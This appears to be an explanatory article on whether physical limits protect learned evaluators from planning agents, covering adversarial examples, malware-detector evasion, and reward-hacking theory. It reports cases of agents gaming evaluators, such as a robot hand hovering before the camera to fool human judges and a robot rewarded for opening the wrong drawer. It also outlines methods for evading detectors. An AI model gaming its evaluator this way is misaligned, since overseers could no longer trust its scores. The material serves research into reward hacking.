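# Physical limits on planners compared with attackers who set an evaluator's input directly

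## How does acting in the world differ from setting an evaluator's input?

An evaluator is a learned function, an animal or a person that takes an input, such as a picture, a sound or a text, and gives it a score or a label. Examples include an image classifier and a person who picks the better of two video clips. Learned evaluators give wrong answers on some inputs. Security researchers have mostly studied these errors by assuming an input-space attacker, who can set the evaluator's input directly, for example by choosing every pixel of an image. An agent that acts in the world has less freedom, because it can only present inputs that its motors, the laws of physics and the order of cause and effect allow. Researchers disagree about how much protection this restriction gives.

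OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from its work with DeepMind on training agents from human judgements. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it, and this fooled the people judging the clips. The robot did this by moving its joints rather than by setting pixel values, so the camera recorded a misleading scene that did exist in the simulation.

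Newer evaluators make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) studies AI models as judges of robot videos. In one trial, a robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The video's last frame shows the monkey held above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model built for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

### Reward models, adversarial examples and planners

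The robot hand had two evaluators, one human and one learned. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, can take thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. So they trained a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour and then stands in for the human. People compared clips one to two seconds long. The network gives each moment a number, and the sum over a clip is the clip's score $R$. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

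$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

and training adjusts the network until these chances fit the recorded choices. With 700 comparisons the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks.

A reward model learns the mistakes of the people whose judgments it is trained on. If they mark the hovering hand as a grasp, the model learns to score it as one. It also makes new errors in situations the comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys.

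An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a learned model give a wrong output. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this definition requires only that an adversary supplied the input, and puts no limit on how it looks or how it came about. Much of the field had a narrower idea in mind, which goes back to examples like the panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). For every pixel value in a photograph of a panda, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error. Then they moved every value by 0.007 in the harmful direction, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The changed picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

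Such a small change works because its effects add up across many input values. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight of average size $m$ and sums the results. Shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values. If the average weight is 0.01, shifting each value by 0.007 raises the sum by more than 10. Attacks of this kind are old, but *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, still describes pixel changes that people often cannot see and that significantly alter a model's predictions.

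The arithmetic depends on controlling all 150,000 values separately. An agent moving a robot arm with seven joints can control only seven values at any moment. Such an agent is a planner if it chooses its actions by the score it expects their outcomes to receive. Its action space is the set of actions it can take. Its reachable set is the set of states it can bring about from where it starts, together with the inputs those states produce.

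### The chain from action to score

A planner affects its score only through a chain of causes. An action changes the state of the world, a sensor turns part of that state into a reading, and the evaluator turns the reading into a score. Different attackers intervene at different points in this chain.

| Who | Controls directly | Has to work through |
|---|---|---|
| Input-space attacker | The sensor reading | The evaluator only |
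| Physical attacker | Objects, light or sound in front of the sensor | The sensor and the evaluator |
| Opponent in a game | Its own moves | The rules, the victim's observations and the victim's responses |
| Planner | Its own actions | The world's response, the sensor and the evaluator |

An attacker who wants to set an agent's observations directly usually has to break into the machine. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks on trained agents by the part of the system they disturb. Of the twelve attacks it compares, ten alter what the agent observes, and it marks none of those ten as physically applicable. Its scenarios for altering pixel values include a virus in the camera's software and tampering with a wireless link. The only attack it marks as physical changes how the environment behaves. The paper's examples of such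 changes include a different road surface and a robot with its weight redistributed.

The robot hand's problem arose at the sensor. A single camera flattens the scene, so a hand in front of an object can look nearly the same as a hand around it. OpenAI's engineers also made their fix at the sensor, adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth. They did not change the robot's actions.

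### Four limits on a planner

Some inputs correspond to no physical state. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and no arrangement of objects and lighting in front of a camera would produce a given one. The theory behind the panda adversarial example starts with changes too small for the sensor or file format to record, so they could not reach the model through a camera. An attacker who feeds values straight into the model can use all of these inputs.

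Other inputs show a possible state that this agent cannot reach. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) gives the example of drivers who want to mislead a self-driving car. They can influence what its camera sees, but they cannot make a building disappear. The street could exist without the building, and a photograph of it would look ordinary, but the drivers have no way to bring that about. The same limit led Christiano and colleagues to drop an earlier method's assumption that researchers could reset the system to any state. In a complicated simulation, a state picked at random will not be reachable.

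Some effects that the agent can produce weaken before they reach the evaluator. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tests adversarial patches, which are patterns meant to hide an object from a detector. The patches cut the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when pasted into the image digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed and applied as stickers, less than a quarter of the digital effect. Printing had altered 99.34% of the patch's pixels, and the camera's readings fluctuated from moment to moment even under controlled conditions. A change of viewpoint can also weaken an effect. The hovering hand depended on the camera's position, and a second camera off to the side would probably have exposed it.

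Finally, an input may exist, be possible to produce and reach the evaluator intact, but still be too hard to find. Attackers usually search with the gradient, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to calculate which way to change each pixel. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) considers a classifier that reports only its top label. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow, but the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker can often find such images by training a substitute model, finding adversarial examples for it and trying them on the original. A proof that the search is hard is not much reassurance either. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the worst small change to an input is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method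 for every case, but approximate searches had still shown 18 published defences to be weaker than their inventors reported.

A planner must find a sequence of actions as well as the input those actions should produce. The Alignment Forum post *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* sketches how a capable agent might get access to the reward model's weights, use the gradient to find states with extremely high scores, and then look for actions that lead to one of them. The author doubts that an agent would follow these exact steps and offers them to make the danger vivid. An attacker who sets the input directly needs only to find a high-scoring state, while a planner must also reach it, which physical limits may make impossible.

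### What an attacker may do is an assumption

Any claim about safety from attack rests on some view of what the attacker can do, and Gilmer and colleagues complain that researchers had stopped defending theirs. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed gave the attacker a randomly drawn example and allowed only small changes to it. They set out five possible rules, from strict to loose:

- The attacker receives an example and may make only changes that a person cannot detect.
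- The attacker may change the example freely as long as its content survives. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers will put up with it.
- Any input will do if it looks genuine to a person, like a disguise that has to get past guards as well as a face-recognition camera.
- Any input will do if it carries a payload, as with spam and malware.
- Any input at all will do. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a false face is in this position when nobody is watching.

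They could not find a convincing real case for the strictest rule, which was the closest to what most of the field was studying. Having to carry out an attack physically is a separate constraint that can be combined with any of the five rules. The phone thief may present any face but has to build it first. A planner is often in much the same position, because its pictures don't have to look innocent but it still has to produce them by acting. The robot hand also had to convince a human judge.

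A defence that withstands small changes to an input can fail when the attacker may make other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for recognising handwritten digits, which had held up against changes of at most 0.3 to any pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). It failed completely when the attacker could repaint the background, as long as the digit stayed legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, typically after about six tries.

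Their other example is a stop sign. Researchers had carefully designed stickers that make a self-driving car misread one. An attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Physical limits can rule out delicate attacks but still allow crude ones, which are often the least sensitive to noise and viewpoint. So anyone who relies on physical limits should do what Gilmer and colleagues asked of the defence papers, and argue for which actions the agent really has and why it has no others.

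### Two opposed claims

Physical limits may not protect evaluators, even if attackers can rarely set an evaluator's input directly. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) observed that all earlier work had let the adversary feed data directly into the classifier. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) calls that kind of access difficult to achieve in the real world, and Gleave agrees that it is rarely possible. However, Gleave also found that a simulated player could beat well-trained opponents through its own bodily movements alone.

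A counterargument is that capable agents escape the limits. Pan et al., in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the abilities of agents trained on faulty rewards, including how finely they could control their actions, and found that more capable agents typically got more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, predicts that exploitation is likelier when a system trains directly on an evaluator's output, and that it depends on the system's abilities and computing resources. If this is right, some of the four limits will last longer than others. Greater skill does not change what a lens can record, but better tools enlarge the reachable set and more computation makes searching easier.

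A recent robot experiment gives the second claim some support, though less than it might seem to. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using the score from Robometer, a reward model that scores eight frames of video. It measured the results from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer has no access to. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and cases in which the robot failed the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before the Robometer training to 24.2% after it.

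Before the Robometer training, the simulated robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of its attempts, so finding this behavior took no exotic input or clever search. Robometer scored those attempts far above the average attempt, because most failures barely move anything. Training makes behavior that scores above the alternatives more frequent. Physical limits gave no protection here because the robot could already produce the wrongly scored behavior within those limits.

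## How can limits on reachable inputs be stated, and what do they guarantee?

One number can express how much better an input-space attacker can do than a planner. Call it the gap:

$$G = \max_{x \in X} S(x) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}\big[S(x_\pi)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of all inputs the evaluator accepts, such as every possible setting of an image's pixels, and $S(x)$ is the score it gives to input $x$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the planner can carry out. The evaluator receives the input $x_\pi$ when the planner follows policy $\pi$. That input depends partly on chance, because motors slip and sensors are noisy, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over the possible outcomes. The first term is the attacker's best score, and the second is the planner's best average score.

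The gap cannot be negative, because an average of scores never exceeds the highest score. It is zero if some policy produces a top-scoring input every time. Extra actions never lower the second term, so they can only narrow the gap or leave it unchanged.

A large gap does not make an evaluator safe. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 points to a pattern of static that no scene could produce, 8 points to a robot that opens the wrong drawer and 7 to one that opens the right drawer. The gap is 992 points, but a planner that maximises its score still opens the wrong drawer. A gap of zero can be harmless if the top-scoring input shows an outcome that people want. The gap measures only how far the agent's limits keep it below the top score, so a guarantee of safety needs a claim about the evaluator's errors on inputs that the agent can reach.

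### Attacks on real objects

Security researchers encountered the same difference when they attacked malware detectors. A typical detector reads a list of numbers computed from an app, not the app itself, so an attacker who has worked out which numbers to change still has to build a working app that produces them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) stated this problem in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

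They start with an object $z$, such as an app, and a feature mapping $\varphi$ that turns it into the evaluator's input, a list of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$. For a planner, $z$ would be the state of the world and $\varphi$ the sensor. In software the mapping usually has no inverse, because many apps share the same list and some lists match no app. The mapping is also not smooth, so the attacker cannot use the gradient to work back from the numbers to the code, the way Goodfellow and colleagues could with pixels.

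The attacker wants the evaluator to give the object some target label $t$. If $h_i(x)$ is the evaluator's score for label $i$, the attacker tries to make this quantity as low as possible:

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

It is negative when the target label beats every other label. The attacker lowers it by applying a sequence of changes $\mathbf{T}$ to the object itself, and the sequence has to respect four kinds of constraint:

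- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker is able to make. Someone disguising malware might be able to add code but not to remove any without breaking it.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object must still do its job, which for malware is the attack it carries. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
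- **Plausibility** means that the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the changes must survive any cleaning before the evaluator sees them, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

Changes to real objects tend to bring others with them. To add a call to some function of the phone's operating system, an attacker must supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on, and these additions alter other numbers on the list. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra alterations side-effect features and write the result as

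$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ is the side effects. Since $\eta$ does not follow the gradient, it may help the attack or hurt it. However, if $\delta$ was already the strongest attack possible on the numbers, side effects can only weaken it or leave it equally strong. This is the same reasoning that keeps the gap from being negative.

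They then prove two conditions for an attack to exist. An attack on the object requires an attack on the numbers that stays within the permitted changes. This is not sufficient on its own, but it becomes sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, with no side effects, as someone who sets pixels can.

The necessary condition is the useful one for a defender, because a proof that no permitted change to the input fools the evaluator also covers every object whose effect on the input stays within those changes. The sufficient condition seldom holds for a planner. Most planners fall between the two conditions. Bad inputs exist, but the agent can produce only some inputs, and only a search will show whether those include any bad ones.

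### How much the constraints stopped malware

Pierazzi and colleagues ran such a search on Android malware, attacking two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN checks an app for thousands of possible components, such as permissions and web addresses, and adds up a weight for each one present. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more components. They trained both on about two-thirds of roughly 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018.

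The researchers gave themselves full knowledge of the detector but could only add code to the malware. They cut working pieces out of harmless apps and inserted them behind a condition that is always false but that automatic analysis has trouble recognising as false. The new code never ran, so the malware behaved as before. Each piece could add at most one permission, and never one that Android lists as dangerous. They first measured each piece's side effects by placing it in a nearly empty app. They then added pieces in order of how much each would lower the malware's score, side effects included, until the detector accepted the app.

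Excluding apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed, the attack fooled both detectors with every app it managed to build. Most transplants took less than 100 seconds. The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more components, but the resulting apps differed little in size and complexity from those that fooled the ordinary detector. Because one transplanted piece can alter many components at once, the number of changed inputs is a poor measure of the attacker's effort and would have led a defender to overrate the hardened detector.

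These limits ruled out most conceivable changes to an app but gave no protection, because enough of the remaining changes lowered the score. A limit on actions does give a guarantee if the evaluator suits it, as with the monotonic classifiers that Pierazzi and colleagues discuss. In these classifiers, an added component can only make an app look more suspicious, so an attacker who can only add components cannot make malware look safer. In an earlier test on Windows malware, this approach produced many false alarms and lowered the detection rate by an average of 13%. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who starts from a harmless app and adds a small amount of malicious code. Pierazzi and colleagues left open whether that would evade detection.

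### Limits inferred from data

The malware researchers knew their constraints because they understood how apps work. For many evaluators, nobody has written the constraints down. For classifiers that read rows of a table, *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from data.

Some combinations of values cannot occur in a real row of data. For example, if all the links on a web page are empty, 20% of them cannot lead to other sites. CaFA uses a database method to search the training data for combinations that almost never occur, and makes a rule against each. It then changes a row until the classifier gets it wrong, keeping each value within its proper type and range. Finally, a logic solver adjusts some of the values so that the row obeys the rules. These adjustments can make the classifier get the row right again, so CaFA tries to adjust as few values as possible.

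The table below compares CaFA with a standard gradient attack run without the rules and with a very loose limit on the size of its changes. Both attacked the same simple neural networks.

| Task | Standard attack: fooled the model | Standard attack: fooled it and obeyed the rules | CaFA: fooled it and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting phishing pages | 100% | 0.3% | 67.0% |
| Predicting bank customers' choices | 100% | 4.9% | 28.4% |
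| Predicting income | 100% | 3.5% | 32.5% |

The rules blocked at least 95% of the standard attack's attempts, but that figure overstates their protection because the attack was not designed to obey them. CaFA was designed to obey the rules, and they still stopped it on about a third of the phishing pages and more than two-thirds of the other rows.

The measured protection also depends on how well the rules describe reality. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time under a weak set of rules and about 30% under a much better one. Even the better set caught only 75% of the impossible rows that Ben-Tov and colleagues planted as a test, and it wrongly rejected about 12% of real rows.

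They then tried the attack on 11 real phishing pages, using CaFA's output to guide edits to each page by hand. They got up to about 55% of the pages past their detector. For one page, they made the web address one character longer with one fewer digit, and added an email function in a part of the code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked. The extracted rules did not help here. A version of CaFA that skipped them and changed as few values as possible did at least as well, because the rules had missed subtle relations between different kinds of links.

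### A linear example

Pierazzi and colleagues add a corollary that an attacker who can freely control only some of the input's dimensions can confine the search to those dimensions. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than data from a real system, gives an idea of how much the attacker loses by this restriction.

Suppose an evaluator adds up 10,000 weighted input values, like the model in the panda arithmetic. Its weights form a list $w$, scaled to length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, each weight could be 0.01 or −0.01. An input-space attacker who may make a change of length $r$ can raise the score by at most $r$, by moving the input in the direction of $w$.

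The agent has only 100 independent controls, each of which shifts the 10,000 input values in a fixed pattern, so it can move the input only within a 100-dimensional subspace. Its best move is in the direction of $w_A$, the part of $w$ that lies inside that subspace, and raises the score by $r \lVert w_A \rVert$, where $\lVert w_A \rVert$ is the length of $w_A$.

If $w$ points in a random direction relative to the subspace, its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over all 10,000 dimensions. The agent's 100 dimensions then contain about 1% of it, so

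$$\lVert w_A \rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{100}{10{,}000}} = \frac{1}{10}$$

For a change of the same size, the agent gets about one tenth of the attacker's gain, so it needs a change ten times as large to match the attacker. If the attacker shifts each value by 0.01, the agent needs a typical shift of 0.1. On an image with values from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is hard to see and a shift of 0.1 is obvious, but a planner often doesn't need to hide its changes.

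Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version. If an input has $d$ dimensions and the attacker can change it only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the smallest change that alters the label is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as it would be without the restriction. The result also covers nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between their labels is close to flat, and it matched the behaviour of the deep networks they tested. They took the result as a sign that classifiers are vulnerable. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as large, which people might still fail to notice in a picture.

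The same formula is more reassuring when the planner has very few controls. Suppose a robot arm's seven joints acted like a random seven-dimensional subspace of an image with 150,000 values. The arm would need to change the image nearly 150 times as much as the attacker would. If the attacker had to shift each value by 0.007, as in the panda picture, the arm would typically have to shift each value by about 1, which is the whole range from black to white, and no scene could supply that much change in the required pattern.

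### Why real weights need not be random

The calculation assumes that the evaluator's weights are unrelated to what the agent controls, but training tends to make them related. A model that detects whether a robot has grasped an object must respond strongly to the position of the hand, which the arm controls. In the numerical example, the agent's gain as a fraction of the attacker's is the square root of the fraction of squared weight inside the agent's subspace. If 25% of the squared weight were in that subspace instead of 1%, the agent would get half the attacker's gain.

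The weights can also favour the defender. If the evaluator gives zero weight to everything the agent can change, the share is zero and no change is large enough. Even where a tenfold larger change would work, the agent may be unable to make it, because arms have joint limits and lamps have a maximum brightness.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on how far real cases are from random in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They compared realistic attacks, which respect the limits of a domain, with attacks that do not. They measured the cosine similarity between the two kinds of change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For the random subspace in the example, the similarity between the attacker's best change and the agent's would be about 0.1. For detectors of botnet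 traffic, which comes from hijacked computers, the average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 on three datasets. Both attacks changed the same feature most, so the realistic attacker could reach the input that mattered most, which helps to explain the high similarity.

On two of the three datasets, the realistic attack moved the input about four times as far as the unrestricted attack did. Part of that difference may come from the set-up, because Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped the unrestricted attack as soon as it succeeded. Training the detector on unrestricted attacks protected it completely against the realistic one, raising accuracy under that attack from 0% to 100% on one dataset.

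Similarities were also high for text classifiers, at 0.89 and 0.92, but these are weaker evidence about random subspaces because they were measured in the model's last hidden layer, where any successful attack has to push towards the wrong label. For Windows malware, unrestricted and realistic attacks pointed in different directions, and training on the unrestricted kind gave little or no protection against the realistic kind. So the overlap varies between domains, and the factor of ten is not a safe default for any of them.

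### When can a proxy never mislead?

Another way to state a guarantee is to ask whether an evaluator ever ranks two policies in the wrong order. A planner that improves its score can then never make the true outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this for pairs of reward functions, which give a reward for each action in each state. One is the true reward and the other is a proxy that the agent optimises in its place, such as a reward model. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total rewards that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each, with later rewards counting for less. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

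$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable for two uninteresting reasons. One is that a reward function is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value and so provides no basis for choosing between them. The other is that the two reward functions are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically.

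One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is misleading because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safe. It omits only the kitchen, which adds at most 1 point, and that is never enough to reverse a difference in proxy reward.

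That safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability in between. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans any other room. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy values them at 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

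Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the full set must be equivalent. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

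where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later occasions counting for less. In an open set, the agent can shift these visit counts slightly in any direction that the environment allows. Each reward function has one direction among these in which its value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small shift raises the proxy's value and lowers the true one. If they are the same, the two functions rank every policy identically.

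Physical limits make a proxy's errors harmless in states that no policy can reach, because the visit counts for those states are always zero and the errors cannot affect how policies rank. A proxy that is wrong only about unreachable states is therefore equivalent to the true reward. But if the errors change the ranking of reachable policies, then on a set this rich they also reverse the order of some pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this, since both sets still contain open sets.

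### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward on a finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. One way to find such a proxy is to gradually turn the true reward into its opposite and stop as soon as two policies that it ranked differently tie, before the order of any pair is reversed. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, as long as the environment has finitely many states and actions.

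*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which proves related theorems about world models, found that this result needs one more condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. With two policies, for example, a reward function can only rank the first higher, rank the second higher or make them tie, so a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward must rank the wrong one higher. The same is true of any number of policies on a line, because any reward function that makes two of them tie makes them all tie. The paper treats the correction as minor, since few realistic sets of policies have this form.

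The theorem shows that some safe proxy exists, but a given proxy may still be unsafe. The construction starts from the true reward, which the designers of a reward model do not have, and training a model on human comparisons gives no reason to expect a safe proxy. Checking a given proxy would mean comparing its ranking with the true one for every pair of policies, and an environment with only 10 states and 4 actions in each has more than a million deterministic policies. A proxy that passes can still fail when policies are added to the set, because additions can create reversed pairs but never remove them.

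Safe proxies may also have little room to differ from the true reward. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues looked for simplified rewards, which can turn a preference between policies into a tie but cannot otherwise change the ranking. A simplified reward could make two of the four deterministic policies tie, but making three tie always made all four tie.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour, because the definition counts every reversal, including small ones and ones that are unlikely to matter. A dishwashing robot's reward may undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but the robot would never find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and suggest that future work ignore small reversals or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it. For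 now, they conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of policies or how hard the agent optimises. They also advise using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing that policy before deployment.

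## What must a physical attack survive that a digital one need not?

Printed adversarial examples are a good way to study the chance variation that the gap formula averages over. An attacker who alters a picture file knows exactly which numbers the classifier will receive, but one who prints the picture and puts it in front of a camera does not, because the printer, the light and the camera all change the numbers.

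### From file to camera

Suppose an attacker moves each pixel value in a photograph of a washing machine up or down by 4, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so that a classifier mislabels it. If the attacker then prints the photograph and shows it to a camera, both printing and lighting can alter those changes. The printer's inks cannot make every colour that a file can hold, so the printer substitutes the nearest ones, and it builds colours out of small dots that run into each other. Under a lamp half as bright, a difference of 4 shrinks to about 2 unless the camera compensates, and a yellowish lamp shifts the colours too.

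A camera captures less detail of a print from farther away because it has a fixed number of pixels. A print that fills 300 by 300 pixels at half a metre fills 100 by 100 at a metre and a half, so each pixel averages what nine recorded before. This averaging nearly cancels the attacker's changes where they alternate between +4 and −4. Tilting the page squeezes the pattern in one direction, and poor focus or a moving camera blurs it. The sensor also adds noise, and the camera's software adjusts the exposure and compresses the file, which discards more fine detail.

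Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured the combined damage in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, and used software to crop and straighten each picture. They did nothing to help the alterations survive. The table gives their results for about 100 randomly chosen pictures per attack, with changes of up to 16 per pixel value. The last column shows how many successful attacks stopped working after printing and photographing.

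| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photos | Attacks destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as with the panda | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on the image files worked worst once the images were printed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to its repeated steps, which find subtler patterns that depend on exact pixel values. Smaller changes were also less likely to survive. When pixel values could change by at most 2, printing destroyed 61.1% of the one-step attacks. When the researchers simulated the effects of printing and photographing one at a time, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 20% of even the most fragile kind of attack, while blur, noise and compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the attacks made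 in many steps.

### The dispute over viewpoints

Photographing a page with a phone held straight over it is an easy test of an attack. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, pointed out that a car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture, then printed them and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found signs altered by the many-step attack only 45% as often as unaltered prints. At a metre and a half, it found them 96% as often, although at that distance it missed most of the unaltered prints too.

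Lu and colleagues found that a coarser pattern, made with the one-step attack against a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from further away. Each pattern seemed to work best at a particular distance. When they drove towards altered signs, YOLO rarely misread them, and they suggested that a car could take a majority vote over video frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make one that worked from most viewpoints, but they left open whether anyone could.

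According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, researchers at OpenAI had an answer within five days. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) confirms that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. But the researchers also made a printed picture of a kitten that a classifier labeled as a monitor or a desktop computer from a range of angles and distances. They did this by designing the picture for many random views at once instead of a single view.

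Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this method Expectation over Transformation. Let $x$ be the original picture and $x'$ the altered one. A transformation $t$ is one thing that could happen to the picture before it reaches the classifier, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and $T$ is a probability distribution over these. The attacker looks for the $x'$ that maximises

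$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

where $P(y \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label $y$, $d$ measures how different the altered and original pictures look, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about that difference. In practice the attacker draws some random transformations at each step and follows the average gradient.

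The same formula works for solid objects if $x'$ is the pattern of colours on a surface and $t$ is the process of rendering the object from some viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed this way, allowing for changes in lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. They took 100 photographs while walking around it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16, and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

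The turtle was a better response to the objection about angles than to the one about distance. Its designers simulated views from every rotation but varied the distance to the camera by only 20%, compared with the threefold change in Lu's test. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested a wider range of distances in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. A classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph.

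However, Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the picture. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time. A detector like YOLO has to find the sign itself, and the sceptics returned to this point in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). In December, three of the four sceptics published attacks that fooled two standard detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) report in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that these attacks also worked as physical objects, though they needed large changes.

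The sceptics were therefore right about the attacks they had tested, but wrong about what a determined attacker could do. Expectation over Transformation has the same form as the planner's term in the gap formula, except that it optimises a picture instead of a policy. A planner that maximises its average score therefore needs no special technique to favour effects that survive noise and changes of viewpoint, as long as it can predict how the noise and viewpoints will vary.

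### Printable colours and smooth patterns

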